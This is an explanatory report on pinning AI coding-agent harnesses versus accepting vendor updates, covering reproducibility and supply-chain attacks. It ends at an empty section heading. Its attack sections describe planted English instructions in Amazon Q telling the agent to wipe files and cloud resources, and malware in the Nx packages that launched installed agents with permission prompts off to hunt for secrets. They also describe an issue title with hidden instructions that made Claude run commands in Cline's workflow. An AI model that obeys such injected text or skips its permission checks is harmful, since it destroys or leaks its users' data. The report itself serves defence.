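# Pinning AI Agent Harness Versions or Staying Current with Vendor Updates

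## What is an agent harness, and how does it get its updates?

An agent harness is the software that runs an AI model as an agent. It consists of the loop that sends text to the model and acts on the reply, the tools the model can use, the permission checks, the built-in instructions and the settings. Well-known harnesses for programming include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Their vendors release new versions often, in some cases every few days. Users can pin the harness, which means keeping it at one version until someone decides to change it, or let it float, which means accepting new versions automatically.

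The harness and the model are separate, though product names make them easy to confuse. A language model takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot open a file or run a command. Anthropic's glossary defines the two this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Sebastian Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "coding harness" for the kind that specialises in software work and "agent harness" for the wider class. The harness and model change on separate schedules but depend on each other. For example, a new Claude model can require a newer version of Claude Code than some users have.

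### One request through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces a small job through OpenAI's harness. The user types a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Before the model receives that sentence, Codex puts a good deal of other text in front of it:

- Base instructions for the particular model, which come from a file shipped inside Codex unless the user's settings name another.
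- A list of tools, including one that runs shell commands, one for planning and one for web search. The user may have added more through MCP, a standard for connecting outside tools to an agent.
- A message about permissions. It describes the sandbox (the restricted space in which commands run), names the folders the agent can write to, and explains when to ask the user first. Codex builds this from text snippets that also ship with the program.
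- Any standing instructions from the user or the project, plus the current folder and the type of shell.

The harness then sends everything to a server where the model runs. The server adds its own system message, which the harness does not control. The model's reply is either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In Bolin's example, it is a request to run a command that prints the README.

Nothing has run on the user's machine yet, and the harness controls what happens next. Chen (2026) explains in *Unlocking the Codex harness* that Codex can pause and ask the user to allow or deny a command, and that one option is to stop asking about commands that begin the same way. If the command is allowed, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model replies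 without calling a tool. If the conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

The model proposes actions, and the harness determines what information the model gets about the job, which actions are available, whether a proposed action runs, and how much of the result the model receives. The harness's protections may also cover less than a user expects. For example, the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools connected through MCP have to supply their own safeguards.

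### Why these updates matter more than most

Any program a developer installs runs with that developer's rights, but a harness, unlike a music player, is designed to use them. According to Cursor's *Deployment Patterns*, agents in the editor can reach whatever the user can reach from their machine, including the company VPN, internal services and private software package registries. On a typical developer's computer, that also includes source code and the keys to cloud accounts. Anyone who controls the next version of the harness could therefore control all of this.

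An update can also change how the agent behaves while the model stays the same, because the prompts and permission rules are part of the program. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) shows several examples within one month. Version 0.86.0 revised the prompt for Codex's orchestrator, the part that hands out work. Version 0.81.0 changed the default model for users of OpenAI's programming interface and fixed the Windows version so that it asks before running unsafe commands under a read-only policy. Each change took up a single line in the release notes, so a reader skimming for new features could easily miss all three.

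### Four delivery routes

Some harnesses update themselves. Claude Code, when installed with Anthropic's installer, checks for new versions at startup and periodically while it runs. It downloads and installs them in the background, and the new version takes effect the next time the user starts the program.

A second route is a package registry, a public store from which developers' tools download software. Anthropic publishes Claude Code on npm, the largest registry for JavaScript. OpenAI offers Codex CLI there too, as well as through an install script and other options.

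The third route is a system package manager, which installs and upgrades software for a whole computer. Examples are Homebrew on Macs, apt on Debian and Ubuntu Linux, and WinGet on Windows. Anthropic runs its own signed repositories for apt and two other Linux package managers, and new versions arrive with the machine's normal upgrades. Updates on this route may pass through a third party, and the delay varies a lot. Crosley (2026), in *Install and Update Codex CLI*, found that Homebrew had Codex 0.163.0 thirteen minutes after OpenAI released it. WinGet was three versions behind on the same day, and over the summer some of OpenAI's submissions to it had waited for weeks.

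The fourth route is an editor's extension marketplace. OpenAI distributes Codex this way for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Extensions update separately from the editor, and Microsoft's *Manage updates in enterprise environments* warns administrators that the policy for editor updates does not affect extensions. A Cursor representative confirms the same separation for that editor in the forum thread *extensions.autoUpdate setting not available via MDM*.

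One computer can hold several copies of the same harness. The Codex extension for VS Code contains its own copy of Codex, which OpenAI has pinned to a version it tested, according to Chen. Anthropic's kits for building agents also include a copy of Claude Code. Pinning the command-line program does not affect these other copies.

### What happens by default

A release channel is a stream of versions that a user subscribes to. The table shows what each product does by default.

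| Product and route | Default behaviour | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's installer | Installs updates in the background; they apply at the next start | "latest" (default) and "stable" |
| Claude Code, Homebrew, WinGet or a Linux package manager | Waits for the user to upgrade | Homebrew and Linux offer both; the user picks one when installing |
| Codex CLI | Checks at startup and offers the update | Stable releases, or alpha builds on request |
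| Codex background server | Installs updates itself, checking hourly | Newest stable release |
| Cursor editor | Downloads updates in the background; the user restarts to apply them | Default, Early Access and Nightly |
| Cursor CLI | Tries to update itself | "stable" and "lab" |

Claude Code has two release channels. "Latest" provides every release as soon as it ships. "Stable" usually runs about a week behind and leaves out any release with a major regression, meaning something that worked before and is now worse or broken. The default channel depends on the installation method, so two colleagues who both follow the official instructions can end up on versions a week apart. Anthropic's installer uses "latest", but its commands for Linux package managers set up "stable", which Anthropic says fits most users. The plain Homebrew package also follows "stable".

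OpenAI uses "stable" differently, to mean a finished Codex release rather than an alpha (a test build). Stable releases reach users with no waiting period. The Codex command-line program normally leaves users to install updates themselves. According to OpenAI's configuration reference, which Crosley quotes, the program checks for updates at startup, and users should turn this check off only where someone manages updates centrally.

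Since version 0.157.0, released on 25 September 2026, Codex can update itself in some cases, so earlier advice that it never does is out of date. By default, it now starts a background server for eligible interactive sessions. If the user installed Codex from the newest-release channel, the server checks for a new version five minutes after it starts and then every hour, and installs any it finds. It usually updates only its own copy. On some older installations, though, the server and the command-line program share one copy, so the program a user types commands into can change without anyone approving the update.

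Cursor updates automatically by default, according to a support reply in the forum thread *Cursor Automated Updates*. Cursor's *Update Access* describes the default channel as tested releases and says it is the only option for team users. Cursor's *Installation* page says the command-line version also tries to update itself.

### How often new versions arrive

Codex CLI gives a sense of the pace. Crosley's dated list of OpenAI's releases has six stable versions in the first fifteen days of October 2026:

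| Version | Released |
|---|---|
| 0.160.0 | 1 October |
| 0.160.1 | 5 October |
| 0.161.0 | 7 October |
| 0.162.0 | 8 October |
| 0.162.1 | 9 October |
| 0.163.0 | 15 October |

OpenAI released versions more often in the preceding days, submitting twelve to WinGet between 22 September and 7 October, from 0.156.0 to 0.161.0. Including the three that followed, there were fifteen stable releases in 24 days. Someone who updated weekly would have moved forward about four versions each time.

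Test builds come out even more often. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Release Channels and Version Management*, counted more than 300 releases of all kinds between January and June 2026, including fourteen alphas in three days. Few people could read the notes for all of these, and some users of other products have made the same complaint. In the forum thread *Cursor updates are becoming hard to keep up with*, one user asks for a way to pause updates for a set number of days. Cursor replied that no such option existed yet, although users could switch to manual updates or turn updates off.

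### Version numbers, hashes and lock files

A version number such as 2.1.89 is a label the publisher chooses to identify a release, so a matching number doesn't confirm that the file itself is unaltered. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and it changes if the file changes. Anthropic publishes a signed list of hashes for each release of Claude Code, so users can compute the hash of the program they downloaded and check that it matches the file on the list.

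Software has components with their own versions. A lock file lists the exact version of every component a project uses, often with a hash for each. Vaughan suggests adding Codex to a project's lock file so that every developer and automated build gets the same version. Without a lock file, projects often accept a range of versions, such as any release whose number begins with 2, which is a limited form of floating.

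Anthropic's installer can fetch a specific release of Claude Code, but pinning it also requires turning off the background updater. One setting stops automatic update checks, and a stricter one blocks manual updates too. The Codex install script accepts a version number as well, and the background server keeps that version when it runs scheduled updates. Homebrew's Codex package offers only the current version, so it can't be used for pinning.

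Users can also fail to pin a version without noticing. One method of pinning Codex puts the version number in a variable on the same line as the install command. Crosley warns that if the variable goes in front of the wrong half of the line, the script installs the newest release instead. A forgotten second copy elsewhere on the machine can have a similar effect. Checking the program's version afterwards catches both mistakes.

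### What can go wrong

Pinning reduces the risk from malicious releases but prolongs the risk from unpatched flaws. A malicious release is a version that carries an attacker's code and reaches users through a normal distribution channel. A floating user may install it within hours, before anyone has noticed, while a pinned user stays on the older version. An unpatched flaw is a security hole in a version people already run. A floating user gets the fix soon after the vendor ships it, but a pinned user stays vulnerable until someone decides to update. In both cases, a user's exposure window is the time during which that user can be harmed.

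Regressions and repeatability are two further concerns, and neither involves an attacker. A regression in an agent harness may be a crash, or it may be a reworded instruction that makes the agent's work slightly worse, which is much harder to spot. Repeatability is whether the same task goes the same way when it is run again next month or on a colleague's machine. Vaughan gives the example of a team whose ten members each run a different version of Codex. An add-on that relies on a feature from version 0.137 might silently fail for the person still on 0.135, and the team could spend an afternoon looking for the fault in its own code.

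## What does a pin hold still, and are an agent's results then repeatable?

Pinning a harness keeps the files from one vendor release unchanged. A running agent also depends on settings from a server, the model, plugins, outside tools, and the text of the project it is working on. Most of these can change while the version number stays the same.

| Layer | Does pinning the harness fix it? | What would fix it |
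|---|---|---|
| The program: loop, permission checks, built-in tools | Yes | The pin itself |
| Bundled components | Yes, if they ship inside the release | A lock file, where the installer fetches them separately |
| Built-in prompts | Yes, except for text the vendor's server adds | Nothing on the user's side, though the user can save what the harness sent |
| Remote configuration | No | Settings kept in a local file |
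| The model | No | A full model ID, until the vendor retires that model |
| Plugins | No | A content hash that the harness checks |
| MCP servers | No | A local copy at a fixed version |
| Project instruction files | No | The project's own version history |

A pin works best on the program itself. For example, version 2.1.160 of Claude Code began asking for permission before writing files that can run code, such as shell startup files, even in the mode that accepts other edits without asking (Anthropic, 2026). Someone pinned to either 2.1.159 or 2.1.160 keeps that version's prompts. Pinning works nearly as well for bundled components, although some packages let the versions of their own components change.

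Pinning also holds most built-in prompts fixed, because they ship inside the program. In Codex, the exception is a system message that OpenAI's server adds, which OpenAI can reword without releasing a new version.

### Settings that arrive while the program runs

Remote configuration means settings that a program fetches from a server while it is running. In Claude Code, a company's administrator can use it to set policy rules in a web console. According to Anthropic, each copy of the program fetches these rules at startup and every hour during a session. The rules control which tools and commands the agent can use and which network destinations it can reach, and with a few exceptions they override the developer's own settings.

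An administrator can therefore change an agent's permissions mid-job, even if the machine's copy of Claude Code has not changed for months, so parts of a long evaluation might run under different rules. Organisations can avoid this by delivering the same policy as a file on disk, which they can copy, compare and keep under version control, but they then have to distribute the file themselves.

The vendor can also withdraw the service that a program relies on. On 18 June 2026 Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, stopped serving people on the individual, Pro and Ultra plans, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Standard and Enterprise subscribers kept their access. Anyone on the other plans who had pinned Gemini CLI still had all its files but could no longer log in with a Google account.

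### Which model is behind the name?

Claude Code's settings accept either an alias, such as "opus", or a full model ID, such as "claude-opus-5-5". Anthropic defines the alias as the current default version of that model family, so the same alias can later select a different version. The full ID refers to one version. Users who specify neither get their account's default model, and an administrator can set an organisation-wide default that overrides the model in users' own settings files.

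Some settings look like pins but still let the model change. Administrators can list the models that their developers may use, but an entry for "claude-opus-5" also permits Opus 5.5, because Claude Code accepts any model name that begins with the entry. Since version 2.1.283, administrators can require exact matches instead. Another setting names backup models. If the main model is overloaded, Claude Code switches to a backup for the rest of that turn and tries the main model again on the next message. It shows a notice when it switches, but in an unattended run nobody may see that a different model did part of the work.

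The effort level, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, can change in a similar way. A key in the user's settings file sets it for Opus 5 and earlier models, but Opus 5.5 and later models ignore that key and start at their own default. A user who moves to Opus 5.5 without editing the settings file may therefore change the effort level along with the model.

A pinned harness can also be too old for a new model. Claude Code stores the capabilities and default effort of the models it recognises, and treats a newer model as unknown. Administrators can set it to handle the new model like an older one, but only from version 2.1.257 onwards.

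### Plugins, outside tools and project files

A plugin is a bundle of extra instructions, commands and scripts that a user adds to a harness. In August Red Hat (2026) warned that plugin updates come with no version pin and no content hash. The install command fetches whatever is on the default branch, the main line of the plugin's code, at that moment, so two colleagues who install the same plugin a day apart can end up with different code. Some marketplaces pin their plugins to a reviewed version, but they choose to do so independently of the harness version. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026).

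Part of a plugin can keep updating even when the plugin is pinned. The software company Atlan offers a plugin that records Claude Code sessions, made up of a wrapper that Claude Code loads and a separate runtime installed on the machine. Atlan has administrators pin the wrapper to a version they have reviewed, but warns that "pinning a wrapper tag does not freeze the runtime." The runtime follows its own release channel and can update whenever Atlan publishes a newer signed version. To restore the old version, an administrator has to run a rollback command on the machine. The unpinned runtime is sensitive because, by default, the plugin records prompts and the data that passes through tools.

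Atlan's guide also shows that a pin is easy to get wrong. The settings file describes the plugin's source in two places, which must match exactly. Setting the version in only one of them is "a misconfiguration, not a partial pin," according to the guide.

MCP servers, which give an agent outside tools over the Model Context Protocol, are even harder to pin. When an agent connects to one, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each, and the harness passes those descriptions to the model. If another company runs the server, it can reword a description or change what a tool does, and the user can't prevent it. Users can pin a server that runs on their own machine, as long as the command that starts it doesn't download the newest version each time.

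Project instruction files are text files that tell the agent how to work on a project. They are stored with the project's code, so any colleague who can edit the code can usually edit them too. Going back to an earlier commit (a saved snapshot of the project) restores the instructions saved in it. It doesn't restore edits that nobody committed, or a user's personal instructions stored elsewhere on the machine.

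### A pin that missed the layer that failed

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is the best-documented case of customers pinning one layer of software while another failed, though it did not involve AI agents. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program whose "sensor" watches a computer for attacks. Customers could choose to run the newest sensor version or either of the two before it. The sensor also received frequent content files describing new attack patterns, and the customers' version policies did not apply to those files.

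At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a faulty content file, which it withdrew 78 minutes later. By then the file had caused more than 8 million Windows computers to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

Customers running a sensor one or two versions behind very likely still received the file, although CrowdStrike never says so outright. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the affected machines as Windows computers with sensor version 7.11 or later that were online during those 78 minutes and received the file. Version 7.11 had come out on 28 February, almost five months earlier, and the version policies covered only the sensor. Customers with sensors older than 7.11 escaped by luck, because the feature that used this file was new in that version.

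CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the sensor since version 7.11. The definition of the new feature listed 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Earlier content files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never read it. The file of 19 July required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read it, went past the end of its data, and crashed Windows.

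So the version customers had tested already contained the bug, and new data triggered it. CrowdStrike accurately describes its content files as configuration data and "not code", but that did not make them safer. The company had released new sensors in stages, starting with its own staff, but not content files. Afterwards it introduced staged rollout for these files too, and gave customers control they had previously lacked over when and where to deploy them.

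Remote settings and automatic plugin updates put harness users in a similar position. A team that tests Claude Code for a week and then pins it has tested that version only with that week's settings and plugins.

### A version number, a tag and a checked hash

Pins also differ in how firmly they hold the layer they cover, depending on who can change what the pin refers to.

- A version number is only as dependable as the place that serves the files. The npm registry does not let a publisher reuse a number for different files, which makes it fairly dependable there. On a publisher's own download server, the user is relying on the publisher not to replace the file.
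- A tag is a name that points to a version, and someone can move it. The tag "latest" is supposed to move. Other tags look permanent, but anyone who controls the code repository can usually point them at something else. Atlan tells administrators never to reuse a wrapper tag. That is a good rule, but a user can't tell from the tag alone whether anyone has broken it.
- A content hash is the firmest pin, because nobody can swap the files unnoticed as long as something compares them with the hash.

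Git, the system that most software projects use to track changes, identifies each commit by a hash of its contents and history, which is why plugin marketplaces use commit hashes as pins. A matching hash shows that a file is the same one somebody reviewed, but not that the file is harmless, and it doesn't cover anything the file downloads when it runs. Pinning by hash also works only if the software compares the hashes.

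### Plugin4Shell: four agents that skipped the check

On 17 September 2026, AIR Security, which sells protection for agent add-ons, reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had all left out that comparison. The report, *Plugin4Shell*, is by Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman.

A marketplace would review a plugin and record the hash of the approved commit. The agent would then request that commit from Git and install the result without checking that it was the right one. Git can sometimes interpret one name in two ways. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could use this to make Git return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw with the same result.

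An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, for example through a stolen maintainer account. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest. The victim did not have to do anything new, because an automatic update could replace an installed plugin. The replacement code would run with the user's permissions, as the harness does. AIR's figure of "millions" counts agents with the flaw, not victims. AIR also has a commercial interest, and says in its report that its own customers were protected.

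The repair is short. As Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes it, the agent should look at what it has actually checked out and stop if that doesn't match the pin. Vendors responded very differently. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fixed in | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, dated 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June but left it out of the release notes |
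| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | GitHub's documentation still described pinned plugins as immune to changes of this kind |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

AIR had told all four vendors about the flaw in June. None had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier that security scanners use to look up known flaws.

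This case complicates the advice to pin everything. The harness enforces a plugin's pin, so an old harness can make even a carefully reviewed pin useless. AIR explains that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem themselves because the agent interprets the pin. Someone who had frozen Claude Code before version 2.1.179 and used the release notes to decide when to update would have seen no reason to hurry, because the nine notes covered matters such as dropped connections and scrolling.

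### How much does the harness affect the result?

If a team fixes every layer it can, will the agent do the same thing twice? The first thing to consider is how much the harness contributes to the agent's results, because that shows how much a pin helps make them comparable.

Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved*, tested one model with two harnesses on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the researchers' own harness and 78% with Claude Code. The researchers then checked the failures by hand, found that the automatic grader had marked correct answers as wrong, and raised the second score to 95%. With the same model throughout, changing the harness added 36 points and correcting the grading added another 17. Anthropic makes both Claude Code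 and Opus 4.5, which may explain part of the 36-point gain.

Other tests have found smaller effects. *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), by the AI research group Epoch AI, looked at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Changing the harness changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

These comparisons are between different harnesses, and two neighbouring versions of one harness will usually have much closer scores. Still, the comparisons show that a score depends on both the model and the harness. Reporting "Opus 4.5 scored 78%" without naming the harness and its version leaves out something that can matter as much as the choice of model.

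### How much do repeated runs differ?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs by repeating the same SWE-bench Verified tests with three models and two harnesses. With the model and harness fixed, the overall score still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was above 1.5 points even with the models' deliberate randomness set to zero.

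Even when total scores have a spread of only 1.5 points, the results differ on many individual tasks. On a 500-task test, 1.5 points is 7.5 tasks. If some tasks were coin tosses and the rest always came out the same way, it would take about 225 coin tosses to produce that spread. (Each coin toss adds 0.25 to the variance of the number solved, so 225 add about 56, and the square root of 56 is roughly 7.5.) Real tasks aren't so neatly divided, and many probably succeed or fail most of the time but not always. Still, the total is far more repeatable than the result on any single task, because lucky and unlucky outcomes partly cancel out.

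If a team tests an update by running the old and new versions once each, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points from chance alone, so a two-point drop would be weak evidence of a real decline. With five runs of each version, the standard deviation falls to about 0.95 points, and a two-point drop starts to look real. Five runs also cost five times as much, and many teams that pin a harness "after testing" have probably not paid for them.

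### Why do identical setups give different results?

One cause is sampling, which adds randomness deliberately. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token.

That should make the output identical every time, but often it doesn't. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He asked an open model for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using the same prompt at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New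 York City".

This happens because a server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round off as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model chooses, and all the text that follows builds on that choice. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control. When the calculations were rewritten so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. People who run an open model on their own machines can make this change themselves, while customers of a commercial model depend on the vendor to make it.

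In an agent's run, a different token can change more than the wording. It may change the command the agent runs, and therefore the output the model reads before deciding what to do next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

The machine that runs the agent's commands also affects scores, so two teams with identical pins can get different results if one uses a larger machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in which only the computing resources available to the agent changed. The model, harness and tasks stayed the same. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest limits and no limits at all. Part of the gap came from tasks that ran out of memory and failed.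 With generous limits, the agent could also succeed with approaches that would have crashed a smaller machine, such as installing large packages.

Runs also become harder to repeat over time. Vendors retire old models, and nobody outside the vendor can then repeat a run that used one. Claude Code drops a retired model from its list of choices even if an administrator has put it there. Websites change too, so an agent that looks up a price or reads documentation may get a different result next month. Zhou and colleagues built the WebArena benchmark (2023) from copies of websites that researchers host themselves, partly to avoid this problem. That works for a benchmark, but an agent doing real work usually needs the live site.

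### What to store for one task

Imagine that an agent in Claude Code 2.1.300, running Opus 5.5, was asked to fix a failing test and deleted the wrong folder. An investigator wants to know why, and whether it is likely to happen again. The version number alone would be of little use. A fuller record would look like this:

| Layer | What to store | What could still differ in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
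| Harness | Version, a copy of the program and its hash | Very little |
| Settings | The final combination of company, project and personal settings, launch options, and the time of each refresh from the server | Switches that the vendor controls |
| Model | Full model ID, effort level, and any switch to a backup model | Serving hardware and batch size; whether the model is still available |
| Instructions | The full text the harness sent, including built-in prompts and tool descriptions | Text added by the vendor's server |
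| Plugins | Commit, plus a hash of the installed files | Anything the plugin downloads when it runs |
| MCP servers | Version of each local server; every request and reply for remote ones | Remote servers that have changed |
| Project | Commit, unsaved changes, and project and personal instruction files | Very little |
| Machine | A hash of the system image, memory, processor and time limits, and the date | Small differences in timing |
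| Outside world | Copies of the web pages and packages the agent fetched | Anything the agent looks up for the first time |
| The run | Every model reply, command, command output and permission decision | The model's next set of replies |

For plugins, the hash should come from the installed files, not the marketplace's list, because Plugin4Shell could make the two differ. An evaluator would also store the grading script, given what Kapoor and colleagues found. The complete record will contain private code and possibly passwords, so whoever keeps it needs permission and secure storage.

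The investigator can use this record to run a replay, which feeds the stored model replies back through the same harness in a copy of the project. This can show whether the harness should have stopped the deletion, and whether a newer version would stop it. A replay gives nearly the same result each time because the model's replies, the least predictable part, don't change.

The other is a rerun, which sends the task to the model again. A rerun can't confirm what happened the first time, but many reruns can give a rough idea of how often it happens. This takes more reruns than people tend to expect. If the agent deletes the folder in 2% of runs, 50 reruns have only about a 64% chance of including at least one deletion. If all 50 are clean, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, so an investigator can't conclude that the problem has been fixed or that it came from a setting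 that has since changed.

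## How have attackers used update channels to reach users of AI agents?

Attackers were using trusted updates to break into computers long before AI agents existed. The method suits them because the victim's own software fetches and runs the malicious release, often with nobody watching. They can also reach many users through a single point of entry, such as the account that publishes releases, the machine that builds them or the server that distributes them.

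### NotPetya, SolarWinds and Notepad++

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. In 2017 attackers broke into its maker's update server and added a backdoor, a hidden way into the user's computer, to some of the updates. The security company ESET later found it in the updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, with clean updates in between. The backdoor had gone unnoticed for more than ten weeks when the attackers used it on 27 June to launch NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but left victims with no way to recover their files. NotPetya then spread by itself through company networks far outside Ukraine, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

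The SolarWinds attackers compromised an earlier step, the building of the software. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence officers placed a tool on the machine that turned Orion's source code into a finished program, and the tool swapped in an altered file during each build. SolarWinds signed the altered program with its own certificate and began shipping it in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed the affected versions. The attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

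The backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a customer who tested the update for a few days would have seen nothing unusual. It went undetected for almost nine months, until the security company FireEye found it in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network.

In June 2025, attackers broke into the company hosting the website of Notepad++, a free Windows text editor popular with programmers. Without changing the program or its source code, they redirected some users' update requests to their own server, which supplied malware. The updater in older versions did not properly check its downloads. The attackers chose their targets and left most users alone, which probably helped them stay hidden. They kept some access until 2 December. The program's maintainer, Don Ho, disclosed the attack in February 2026.

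### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's coding agent, and its VS Code extension had more than 950,000 installs by July 2025. An outsider got an access token (a long password that programs use) from the automated build settings of the extension's public code repository. The token had more permissions than it should have, and the outsider used it to add a file to the code. Amazon's own release process then built the extension and published it as version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

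The harmful part of that release was largely English text instructing the agent to return the user's machine to nearly its factory state and delete the user's files and cloud resources. A conventional program would have needed code to find and delete each of them, but an agent already has the tools and can work out the steps.

According to Amazon, a syntax error stopped the instruction from running, and no customer lost anything. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the error was deliberate and the release was meant as a warning. Amazon learned of the problem from security researchers on 23 July and published a clean version, 1.85.0, the next day. The bad version had been available for about six days. Because the instruction had never run, users only had to update.

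### The Nx packages, August 2025

Nx is a tool for building large JavaScript projects, with about four million downloads a week on npm in 2025. An attacker exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows and stole the token used to publish Nx to npm. The attacker used it to release several malicious versions on the evening of 26 August. These versions stayed available for between four and five and a half hours, depending on the source. A user reported them on the project's GitHub page about two hours after the first one appeared.

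The malicious code searched for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If the machine had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q's command-line agent, the code started that agent with its permission prompts turned off and asked it to look for files worth stealing. Nothing was wrong with the agents' own releases. The attacker used the agents because they were already installed, could read the user's files and took instructions in ordinary language.

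The code then created public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts and uploaded what it had found to them. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets in these repositories.

Some victims had not chosen to install anything. The project's editor extension, Nx Console, fetched the newest version of Nx when the editor opened, so just opening a project that evening could expose a user to the attack.

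Cleaning up took much longer than removing the package. Victims had to find and delete the public repositories, replace every stolen credential, and repair startup files that the code had edited. Over the next few days, attackers used GitHub tokens from the first wave to make thousands of private repositories public, so anyone slow to replace a token could be harmed again.

### Cline, February 2026

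Cline is an open-source coding agent. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program. According to The Hacker News, the only change was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that runs on the user's own machine. The release was available for about eight hours, until 11:30 a.m. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, and Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline's extensions for VS Code and JetBrains editors were unaffected.

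Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the malicious release did not start the background service that OpenClaw relies on. But whoever held the token could have put almost anything in the release and reached the same people.

The attacker probably got the token through an AI agent. Cline's developers used Claude to sort the problem reports posted on the project's GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a report with instructions hidden in its title could make Claude run commands, because the developers had given it far more access than sorting required. An attacker could go on to obtain the credentials for Cline's nightly test builds. An attacker could also use them to publish to ordinary users, so the looser security around the test builds put every release at risk.

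Khan published his findings on 9 February. Cline fixed the workflow quickly, but its developers cancelled the wrong token when they tried to cancel the exposed ones. The Hacker News reports that the attacker used the weakness Khan had described, though nobody had identified the attacker.

Cline then revoked the stolen token, released version 2.4.0 and changed its publishing process so that the build system proves its identity for each release instead of storing a long-lived token. Users had to update Cline and remove OpenClaw separately, because the update did not uninstall it.

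### LiteLLM and axios, March 2026

Many agents and other AI programs are built with LiteLLM and axios, though neither is itself an agent. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers calling themselves TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software.

TeamPCP had got LiteLLM's publishing token through another project's update. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning its version. TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy a few days earlier, and the tampered scanner leaked the token.

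The malicious versions of LiteLLM stole cloud keys, passwords and other credentials. Callum McMahon, a developer at the AI company FutureSearch, discovered the attack when his computer ran out of memory. An MCP server running inside Cursor had installed LiteLLM as one of its components, and a mistake in the malicious code meant it kept starting copies of itself. Without that mistake, the attack might have lasted longer.

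PyPI blocked the releases within a few hours. FutureSearch later counted about 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. Many of those were automated builds, so probably far fewer people were affected. Anyone who had run either version had to replace every credential the machine could reach.

Axios, which JavaScript programs use to send web requests, is far more widespread, with around 100 million downloads a week. Attackers used a fake company and a fake online meeting to trick its lead maintainer into running malware, then took over his npm account. On 31 March they published two malicious versions. These installed an extra component that gave the attackers remote control of Windows, Mac and Linux machines. Google linked the attack to a North Korean group.

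Automated scanners flagged the new component within minutes, and npm removed the releases after about three hours. The security company Huntress still saw at least 135 affected machines among its customers, the first of them 89 seconds after publication. Few people could have decided whether to update in that time. Many projects use bots that propose each new version of a component as soon as it appears, and some accept the proposals automatically.

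A workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac programs, including the Codex command-line harness, downloaded and ran the malicious axios. The workflow had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that a program comes from OpenAI. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had taken the certificate, but replaced it and told Mac users to update by 8 May, after which older versions might stop working. The attack on axios could therefore force someone who had pinned Codex on a Mac to update.

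### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026

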